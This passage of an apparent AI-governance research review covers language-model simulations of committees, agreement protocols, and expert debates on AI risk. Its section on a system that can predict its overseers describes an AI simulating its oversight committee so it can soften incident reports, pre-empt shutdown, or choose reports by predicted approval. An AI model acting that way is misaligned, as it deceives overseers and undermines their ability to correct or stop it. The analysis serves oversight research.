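The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year to set US interest rates, is a good test case because it has a long public record. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated its meetings in five stages with language-model agents. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), agents read economic reports, debated and voted. The paper reported 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024, which works out at 15 of 16 scheduled meetings, too few to support a strong conclusion.

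*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) covers 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Twelve copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play the voting members. Each gets a biography, the economic data available at the time and summaries of recent news and speeches, and privately forms a view of the right interest rate. The agents then discuss the economy in one round and the rate in the next. Junior members speak first so that senior members do not influence what they say. The simulated chair proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members object, and calls a vote.

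The simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold the interest rate in 91% of the 218 meetings. The committee held the rate in 144 of them, so always predicting "no change" would have been right 66% of the time. The 74 meetings where the rate changed are a better test. The simulation got the direction right in 92% of those, compared with 66% for a simple Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

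GPT-4o can recall many of these decisions when asked, so Kazinnik and Sinclair checked whether its simulated results came from memory. The average error was nearly the same for meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 (0.082 percentage points) and for later ones (0.091). The largest errors came at well-known emergency meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, where relying on memory would be expected to make errors smaller.

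Still, an earlier version of the simulation predicted the exact rate in only 54% of meetings, and its accuracy was much lower in a validation exercise that *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026) calls "unconditional". Holm-Hadulla, an economist at the European Central Bank, also pointed out that every agent receives the same information. Real members read different things and talk to different people. In the example of the five-person board, the vote depended on something that only one member knew.

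More importantly for Direction 22, Kazinnik and Sinclair found that mechanically combining the agents' individual views predicted the rate just as well as having them discuss it. Dissent rose by about 40% when they removed the discussion, and they conclude that deliberation helps the committee to converge. That may well be true of the Fed, where dissenting votes are rare anyway, but the same pattern would appear if language models changed their answers to match one another more readily than people do.

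### Simulated groups agree too much

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared simulated groups with real ones on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. People often start out wrong and sometimes change their answers in discussion. Because the puzzle has a right answer, a researcher can tell whether a group agreed on it or on a mistake.

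The human discussions came from DeliData, a public collection of 500 online group chats. Shao used 400 of the groups to adjust the set-up and kept 100 for the test. For each person in those 100 groups, Shao created an agent, gave it the answer the person had chosen before the discussion and, in the main version, told it to reason from that answer and defend it. Models that choose their own answers solve the puzzle far more often than people do, so any improvement would have been weak evidence about the effect of discussion. The agents never saw the human conversation or the solution. They took turns to post a message or pass, and then gave final answers. All ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in either chat or reasoning mode.

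How often the human groups agreed depends on which answers we count. About a fifth of the participants never posted anything. If we include their last recorded answers, 24% of the groups agreed fully. The figure is 57% if we count only people who posted, and 52% if we count only submitted answers. The fairest comparison is probably with the 45 groups in which everyone posted, because the agents almost never stayed silent. Of those groups, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, gaps of about 34 and 44 percentage points. Using submitted answers gives almost the same gaps. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but this is less worrying because the comparison planned in advance showed an even larger gap.

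Agreement also did not reliably mean that a group was right. Shao ran a version of the puzzle that replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, so that the agents could not rely on having seen the famous answer in training. The table shows the results for all 100 groups, using the 24% count for the humans.

| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
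|---|---|---|
| Humans, original puzzle | 11% | 13% |
| Agents in chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% |
| Agents in reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
| Agents in chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Agents in reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

On the reworded puzzle, nearly every group in reasoning mode reached agreement, but three quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer. Shao concedes that the reworded rule is less natural, so it may be harder. But someone who saw only the level of agreement could not have known that these answers were wrong.

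To find out how much the agents influenced one another, Shao reran the original puzzle without letting them see one another's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32% to under 5%, so exchanging messages had produced most of the agreement and nearly all of the shared mistakes. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, apparently because many agents abandoned the answer they had received and solved the puzzle themselves. The chat-mode result makes the Fed finding harder to interpret, because Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee may also be converging for reasons that have little to do with central bankers. They used a different model, though, so the result does not prove them wrong.

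Subtracting 34 points from any simulated consensus may not correct it, because the size and even the direction of the error may depend on the question. Shao found the opposite error in a small trial with five groups of students who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did, though five groups are far too few to rely on. In a further check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the agents also agreed too often on the Wason task. Stronger models might do better, though the reasoning mode overshot by more than the chat mode.

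Excess agreement is a bad error in a simulation of a committee that oversees AI. If a simulated lone objector gives way too easily, the real committee would look more willing to accept a risk than it is.

### Stand-ins for absent members

Predicting what one absent person would contribute is a smaller task than predicting a whole meeting. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried the smaller task at DeepMind, using 1,662 recorded rounds of the mediation process with 2,290 participants. The person still writes the opening opinion. A language agent reads that opinion and the mediator's draft statement, then critiques the draft on the person's behalf.

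Jarrett and colleagues argue that a stand-in need not copy the person's words, as long as the group ends up with an equally good result. They measure how far it falls short as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^{*},\tau\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is how the real people behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves with stand-ins in it, and $\tau$ is the procedure that turns their contributions into a final statement $\omega$. $Q$ gives each member's payoff from that statement, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the average payoffs in the two cases, so zero is a perfect score. The maximum is taken over all the procedures and ways of scoring payoffs under consideration, so a stand-in must do well under every one of them.

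The experiment tested less than the definition requires, since it used only one mediator and one model to estimate the payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on people and questions not in the training data. Estimated payoffs stayed about the same whether fine-tuned stand-ins replaced one person's critique or everyone's. Stand-ins without fine-tuning made the payoffs clearly worse.

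In one published example, a participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model simulating this participant produced the same warning. The smaller model's output omitted the warning and instead agreed with the draft and praised how well it captured the nuances.

The group's final statement might not have revealed that mistake. When another language model compared the final statements, the choice of stand-in for a single member made little difference. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A lone dissenter could therefore be poorly represented without much visible effect on the outcome. The payoffs are also a model's estimates, and no participant judged whether the stand-in had represented them. The members never read one another's contributions,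 so the experiment provides no evidence about persuasion.

On Habermolt, the public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users, the agents also write the opinions. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins a discussion on its own when the notes seem to cover the topic. In May 2026, Low, Duys and colleagues reported in *HABERMOLT* that the site had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. Opinions written from the notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the specific topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1), although only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a topic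 instead of the user's.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but nobody knows how many looked. A correction also leaves the agent's earlier contributions to other discussions unchanged, so an agent that joins many discussions can spread the same misunderstanding across them. A company would presumably watch its representative more closely than the users of a public website do, but doing so would reduce the time it saves.

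Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the opinions into one statement, with two language models as judges. The live site's method was the most representative, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for giving a policymaker something to act on. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, which is plausible, but the judges disagreed about whether the specific statement was less representative. In clear-cut comparisons of how well the statements represented the agents' views, one judge preferred the baseline summary to the specific statement 74% of the time, while the other preferred the specific statement 87% of the time.

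### Leike's simulated public

Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment work, wanted to use simulated deliberation to align AI systems. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023), he observed that technology companies were mostly deciding by themselves how AI systems should handle contested questions about values. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could decide instead, but a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and there are millions of such questions.

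Leike proposed collecting a set of these questions and recording people from varied backgrounds as they discuss them, with AI assistants to help with the facts. Developers would then fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. For any new question, copies of the model given different backgrounds would discuss it and reach an answer through a voting rule or a compromise. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that a user could press to object. A simulated panel would then discuss the reply, and if it disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

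This is close to Critch and Krueger's idea of a system that fills in the gaps in a committee's brief instructions. People might write an AI system's basic rules through a democratic process, and the simulation would apply them to cases too numerous for people to judge. But the principals are the general public, and the proposal gives rival developers no reason to share control or slow down.

Leike acknowledged that simulating how people change their minds was technically hard and that nobody would be accountable for a bad decision. He thought the most informative test would be to compare a simulated panel's decision with a real one's, but this was also the most expensive test. He also suggested making simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, although this would make the simulation somewhat less accurate. Shao's agents agreed too readily on the Wason task without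 being instructed to.

There is little sign that OpenAI built the button or the panels, but others were exploring similar ideas. In the same month, a Deliberative Alignment Forum began seven months of discussions, described in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). Four of the people Leike had thanked took part. One of them, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine, DeepMind's digital representatives and Habermolt. Jarrett and colleagues presented their digital representatives at a workshop that same year, according to *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). Their method resembles Leike's plan for imitating individuals, but their stated aim was to test decision procedures cheaply before using them on people, while Habermolt's builders wanted to extend democratic participation. Shao's replay comes closest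 to the test Leike considered most telling, and the simulated groups failed it.

Some critics would not want such a system even if it passed. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, and Jarrett and colleagues themselves warn against using their stand-ins to replace human accountability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative approaches tend to overlook how organised factions compete for power in politics. That objection seems even stronger for the committees in ARCHES, which may include competing companies and governments. An agent playing a company has no market share to lose, so it may concede points that the real company would not.

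### A system that can predict its overseers

Better simulations would worsen the conflict between Direction 22 and the private discussions that Direction 21 is meant to protect. The work on the Fed suggests that keeping outsiders out of the meeting may not be enough. Kazinnik and Sinclair built simulated members from biographies, speeches, news and economic data, then tested what would change the committee's decision. When a president demanded a particular rate from the chair alone, the other members outvoted the chair. When the president made the demand in public, the members' own preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what the president had asked for. Replacing four of the twelve members with historical "hawks", who tend to favour higher rates, moved the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points in a scenario of high inflation and a weak economy. Real members might behave differently from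 these simulated ones. Kazinnik and Sinclair wanted to study how to design institutions, but anyone who hoped to influence the committee would ask the same questions.

An AI system could run such experiments on its own overseers. If it predicted that an incident report would lead one member to propose a shutdown, it could steer the committee by describing the incident more mildly, or make itself harder to shut down before the member spoke. Steering could also be unintentional. A system that chose among draft progress reports by predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine chooses among statements, would tend to pick reports that discourage awkward questions. Language models can change people's opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and found that the models substantially influenced their views.

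The safeguards in ARCHES handle leaks better than predictions. It is fairly clear what ignoring a leaked transcript would mean, but much less clear what a system should ignore if it has worked out the likely discussion from public speeches. Critch and Krueger also suggest inspecting the system for signs that it is deducing private information, then restoring an earlier version and repairing it to disregard what it deduces. This requires tools that can reliably detect such deductions inside a model.

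A committee could also have its own staff run the simulation on a separate model and pass only the conclusions to the system it oversees. This would keep the members' confidential notes out of the system's reach. But it would not prevent the system from building its own simulation, and the Fed study needed only a general-purpose model, GPT-4o.

The errors in current simulations do not offer much protection either. A system that fills in a committee's instructions has to simulate dissent accurately, and Shao's results suggest that simulations do this badly. But a manipulator only needs to know which of two messages is more likely to work, and can be wrong quite often and still succeed if the committee meets every month.

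## Mathematical procedures for reaching agreement on facts

Three quarters of the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer to Shao's reworded puzzle. A service that settles disputes about facts, as Direction 23 proposes, would have to do better, and its users would want some assurance of that before relying on it. Critch and Krueger suggested starting from game theory research on when rational people can go on disagreeing. In 2024, four researchers built on that work and described a procedure that a real AI system could run. They proved that, under certain conditions, the procedure brings people's estimates closer together and makes them more accurate.

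### Agreeing without comparing notes

Suppose a machine has one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of four components. A fault in component 2 or 3 would be dangerous. Alice has run a test that shows whether the fault is in the first two components or the last two. Bob has run one that shows only whether it is in component 4. The fault is really in component 1. Alice knows that it is in 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of danger at 50%. Bob knows only that it is not in 4, so he puts the chance at 67%.

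They take turns announcing only their estimates. Alice says 50%. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said 50% whatever her test result. He says 67%, from which she learns that he has ruled out component 4. She had already ruled it out, so she says 50% again. Bob can now infer that the fault is in 1 or 2, because if Alice's test had narrowed it to 3 or 4, she would have known from his answer that it was in 3 and said 100%. His estimate therefore falls to 50% as well.

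The equal odds that Alice and Bob started with are their prior, the probabilities a person holds before seeing the evidence. Their estimates after seeing it are their posteriors. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Once Alice and Bob can infer nothing more from each other's announcements, their estimates must be the same.

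For this to work, both people must be honest, revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires (economists call such people Bayesians), and know what the other could have found out. Bob could make sense of Alice's second "50%" only because he knew how her test worked.

Agreement can also leave useful information unshared. Suppose two companies each supply one component of an AI system. Each component comes in version A or B, with equal odds, and the system is dangerous if the versions match and safe otherwise. Each company knows only its own version. Both put the chance of danger at 50%, so they agree at once, and repeating their estimates would not change either one. If they told each other their versions, they would know whether the system is dangerous.

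### How long the conversation takes

Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long the conversation might last. Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), started from the guess that this was the catch, and that honest people go on disagreeing because settling a question would take them too long. He proved the opposite. Two Bayesians who have a common prior and keep announcing their estimates will probably come close to agreement after a number of messages of the order of

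$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between their estimates that they will accept, and $\delta$ is the chance that they fail to get that close. If both are 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The limit does not depend on how much the two people know. Each message needs only two bits, enough to choose among four words.

People in real conversations don't update their beliefs like Bayesians with a common prior. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that it is 90%. Most people in her place would be pleased to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If the two were Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her own estimate already takes account of what his 5% revealed.

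The calculations needed to reach agreement are harder than the conversation. Aaronson described how people with limited computing power could imitate Bayesians, but the time this takes is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1. He conceded that the method is not practical. He also called whether the agreed estimate matches reality "irrelevant" to his analysis, though it matters a great deal to anyone overseeing a dangerous system. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists the question of when the estimate will be roughly correct as open.

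### Different starting points

People with different priors have no such guarantee. Aaronson found it hard to see how anyone could defend such a difference. He argued that something must have caused it, such as a teacher or a career, and that the two people presumably had the same prior before then. Tracing the causes back far enough leaves only their genes, and it is odd to put much trust in an opinion that one would not hold with different genes. This is a reason to think people should have a common prior, but they may still not have one. Hellman and Samet, in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, found that common priors are rare, in a precise mathematical sense, unless people's information has a special structure.

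*Almost common priors* (Hellman, 2013) defines a "prior distance", which measures how far people are from having a common prior and is zero when they have one. This distance limits the bets they can knowingly make with each other. For example, if the distance is 0.1 and the most anyone can win or lose is £100, it cannot be common knowledge that each side expects to gain £10.

Hellman also proved that the distance can only shrink as people learn more, and he found an upper limit on how many steps of learning it takes to reach a common prior. But these results only help when people have something left to learn. If two developers have seen all the same evidence, and one started out ten times as worried as the other, announcing their estimates gives neither of them new information. This may be partly why experts have argued about AI risk at length without converging.

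### Judging forecasters by their record

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced the perfect reasoner with someone whose forecasts have a good track record. In their example, a doctor works with a predictive model trained on data from far more patients than she has seen. She notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch, so neither should simply defer to the other.

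For each patient, the model gives a probability that the patient has, say, a certain disease, and the doctor replies with her own. They take turns revising their probabilities until two successive answers are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Then both learn whether the patient had the disease, and the next case begins.

The procedure works if both parties are "conversation calibrated". Under ordinary calibration, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Conversation calibration requires this separately for each answer that the other party has just given. For example, take all the patients for whom the model's answer was 20% and the doctor then replied 40%. If she is conversation calibrated, 40% of those patients turn out to have the disease. For the model's answers in round $k$, the condition is

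$$\sum_{t \in S_k(v',\,v)} (v-y_t)=0 \quad \text{for every } v' \text{ and } v$$

Here $S_k(v',v)$ is the set of cases in which the conversation reached round $k$, the doctor had just said $v'$ and the model answered $v$. The outcome $y_t$ of case $t$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The model's errors over the cases in $S_k(v',v)$ must cancel out. The full definition groups the doctor's answers into ranges and tolerates small errors. This condition involves only the latest two answers, whereas a Bayesian has to take the whole conversation into account.

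To see why this leads to agreement, suppose the model answered 20% for each of 100 patients and the doctor answered 40%. Since the doctor is calibrated, 40 of them have the disease. Collina and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. This averages 0.28 for the model's answer and 0.24 for the doctor's. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the difference between their answers. So whenever a calibrated party gives an answer that differs from the other's by more than $\varepsilon$, the average squared error in those cases falls by more than $\varepsilon^2$.

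This can't go on for long, because the error can't fall below zero. As long as at least a fraction $\delta$ of the cases remain unsettled, each round cuts the average error over all cases by about $\varepsilon^2\delta$ or more. The error was at most 1 to begin with, so the number of rounds $K$, counting each answer as a round, has the limit

$$K \leq \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the doctor and the model come within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds. This is a worst-case limit, and more rounds than any doctor would sit through. If the opening estimates are no worse than always saying 50%, the error starts at 0.25 or less and the limit drops to 250 rounds. A conversation could last that long only if the estimates kept getting more accurate.

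The formula matches Aaronson's, but the estimates are now also guaranteed to become more accurate. After $k$ rounds, their average squared error is about $k\varepsilon^2\delta$ lower than that of either party's opening estimates. This also gives some protection against groupthink, because two parties that drifted together towards a falsehood would stop being calibrated, and comparing their estimates with the outcomes would reveal this.

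### Exchanging recommendations

Doctors may find it easier to recommend a treatment than to state a probability. In a second version of the procedure, the parties exchange only recommended actions. They agree once each rates the other's recommendation within $\varepsilon$ of its own on a scale of usefulness from 0 to 1. The limit is then about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds when both numbers are 0.1. This is lower than in the first version because each round of disagreement raises the average usefulness in the disputed cases by $\varepsilon$, while each round in the first version cut the error by only $\varepsilon^2$. The limit also doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, whereas the limit for exchanging estimates is 20 times as high for 20 separate quantities as for one.

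In this version, both parties judge an action by the same scale of usefulness, so it suits a doctor and her software better than it suits rivals. Two AI companies might agree exactly on the odds of an accident and still recommend different release dates, because only one of them profits from an early release. Direction 24 covers planning disagreements like this one.

### What each party has to do

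Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that satisfies the calibration condition, no matter who it converses with. In the version that exchanges estimates, the model's first answer is unchanged. For later answers, the system groups past conversations by round and by the doctor's latest answer. If she has just said 40% in round 2, the system chooses its next answer using the outcomes of earlier cases in which the doctor also said 40% in round 2. These later answers therefore involve no new reasoning about the patient.

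The doctor also has to be calibrated in every round, and it is unclear how many people would be. Collina and colleagues proved theorems but did not run a trial with people. Someone who repeats her first opinion regardless of the model's answer will often fail the calibration test, and the guarantee of quick agreement then no longer applies.

The parties also give no reasons, so the procedure is quite different from the patient questioning that Critch described to Filan. Exchanging probabilities would not have revealed that the two people in his privacy example meant different things by "distress". But they would have had to define the word before they started, because somebody has to record whether distress occurred.

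### A mediator in the middle

With more than two parties, requiring each to be calibrated for every combination of the others' answers is infeasible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parties. Collina and colleagues found that it is enough for one distinguished party to be calibrated with respect to each of the others separately, and for the others to be calibrated only with respect to that party. Once everyone is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the distinguished party, any two of them are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. For example, if the distinguished party puts a risk at 50% and two companies put it at 46% and 54%, each company is within five points of the distinguished party, so all three agree to within ten points.

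A converted model can take this role and act, in effect, as a mediator. Like the workshop organiser in ARCHES, it can help the others settle a question without knowing the answer. The companies don't need a record of successful dealings with one another, which rivals may not have. However, the conversation takes longer, with a stated limit of $2n/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds for $n$ parties, or 10,000 for five parties at the usual values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

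Rivals might also like that they exchange only probabilities and can keep the underlying evidence to themselves. But every party sees every estimate, and the estimates can reveal the evidence. In the example of the faulty machine, Bob worked out Alice's test result from two numbers.

A company could also lie about its estimates. The converted model stays calibrated against any partner, so a liar could not keep pushing it in the wrong direction. However, this guarantee is an average over many cases, so a company could report honestly on a thousand small matters and lie about the only important one. The limit on rounds also does not cover a fraction $\delta$ of the cases, which may include important ones.

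### One danger, judged once

The doctor and the model build up their record over many patients, learning what happened to each. Collina and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ cases are enough for two parties exchanging estimates. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, that is a billion cases, ignoring constant factors. The proven limit is then still 2,000 rounds, and it approaches 1,000 only as more cases accumulate. For five parties, the corresponding number of cases is about $10^{22}$. These figures cover the worst case, so ordinary problems might need far fewer.

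Some questions about AI systems do recur. A joint committee could forecast whether each software update will pass its security tests, or whether a new model will cause a reported incident in its first month. An automated monitor that scores millions of actions a day could collect a billion cases, though human overseers could not. The procedure might be useful for questions like these with little change.

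Critch and Krueger worried most about whether a new system will cause a catastrophe. Overseers have no earlier cases of this to learn from, and the theorems give no reason to think that a good record on minor incidents carries over to catastrophes. Ten percentage points is also a very loose standard of agreement for this question. One overseer could put the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 9%, and the procedure would count the dispute as settled. Tightening $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point raises the limit from 1,000 rounds to 100,000, and the sufficient number of cases from a billion to $10^{15}$.

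Collina and colleagues have a version for a single case, but it requires Bayesians who share a correct prior. They imagine two such people discussing a long series of cases drawn at random from that prior. Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation calibrated, so nearly all of these conversations are short. The first conversation is as likely to be short as any other, so it is probably short. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the limits are 3,000 rounds for estimates and 151 for actions.

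The probability in this guarantee is calculated from the prior, so two developers who share a mistaken prior could agree quickly and still be badly wrong. For a new kind of AI system, nobody can check the prior in advance. Developers who disagree about whether the system is safe may well not share a prior.

The paper aims to make human–AI collaboration work under realistic assumptions, and its main example is medical. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants helped fund the research, so it has some connection with AI safety, but it does not address sharing control of an AI system.

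### The cost of agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long it would take people and AI systems to coordinate, and when the necessary computation is feasible. The version that appeared in March 2026, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, covers $N$ parties who have no common prior and must agree on $M$ objectives. They can do so after a number of messages of the order of

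$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of possible situations that the parties must consider for each objective. The first term covers reaching a common prior and extends Hellman's result. The second covers agreeing once the parties have that prior and extends Aaronson's. Aaronson's limit did not depend on the number of possible situations, but this one does because the parties start without a common prior. If 20 yes-or-no facts bear on a question, there are about a million possible situations, and with 30 facts there are about a billion.

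Nayebi's proof relies on continued disagreement eventually producing a message that surprises someone and so rules out some situations that person had considered possible. Two developers who have seen the same evidence and know each other's priors would never surprise each other. The formula therefore seems to offer little help with the disputes that are hardest to settle.

Nayebi also proved that, in some cases, every method needs at least about $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of communication. He concludes that trying to give AI systems "all human values" is intractable, and that people should first agree on a short list of objectives. The limit is a serious obstacle if the list is enormous, but a mild one for a committee. With five institutions, ten objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 830 bits, roughly 100 characters of text, though it leaves out a constant factor.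 A stronger lower limit does grow with $D$, but it applies only to a restricted class of procedures, so a cleverer procedure might avoid it.

Limited computing power makes agreement much harder to reach. Nayebi considered two parties who already have a common prior, accept very loose agreement on one objective, and try to imitate perfect Bayesians. The limit for his procedure is a number with about 19 trillion digits, far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Collina and colleagues avoid such a large limit by requiring calibration instead of an imitation of perfect reasoning, which is a good reason to use their approach wherever outcomes are available.

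Disagreements about rare dangers are also hard to detect in procedures where the parties estimate one another's beliefs by randomly sampling possible situations. Nayebi showed that if two parties' priors are a distance $\nu$ apart, they may need about $1/\nu$ samples before exchanging any messages. If one party thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible and the other puts it at one in a million, they could need hundreds of thousands of samples just to discover that they disagree. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations where safety is most at stake, but overseers would first have to agree on which situations those are.

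## Attempts to settle expert disagreement about AI risk

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction, so people who disagree about that risk have to rely mostly on argument. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people who disagreed sharply about whether AI will destroy humanity and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The project is probably the closest trial involving the kind of dispute Direction 23 was meant for, although the moderators were human and the participants did not jointly oversee any AI system.

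The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were mostly new to the arguments about AI and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. FRI therefore planned a smaller project that dealt only with AI.

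### Eight weeks of argument

Adversarial collaboration requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of 11. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of its members.

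Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

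By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussion probably contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

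Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* that December.

### Why the best crux settles so little

The project used "crux" to mean a near-term question whose answer would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 cruxes. Participants then spent roughly ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

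The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Some version of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only 7.

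Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the capabilities, the gap will widen to about 30.3 points, and if they don't, it will narrow to 19.2. To average the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's estimates of how likely the finding is into a single figure, 22.2%. The expected gap is then

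$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

The question closes about one point of the gap, or roughly 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

By Yael's estimates, the expected gap would not shrink. Her forecasts after the answer must average out to her forecast today, or she would already have a reason to change it. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does. Even if Blake's 15% is right, the gap shrinks by less than two points on average.

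Resolving a crux could close nearly all of the gap between two people's forecasts if they agreed on what the answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so in 2030 they will almost entirely agree. But Blake and Yael disagree about what the evidence means, and the same finding would raise Yael's forecast by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02.

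Very confident people should also expect their forecasts to change little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already makes 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised the forecast tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the capabilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The groups were more likely to converge through METR not finding them, which would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%.

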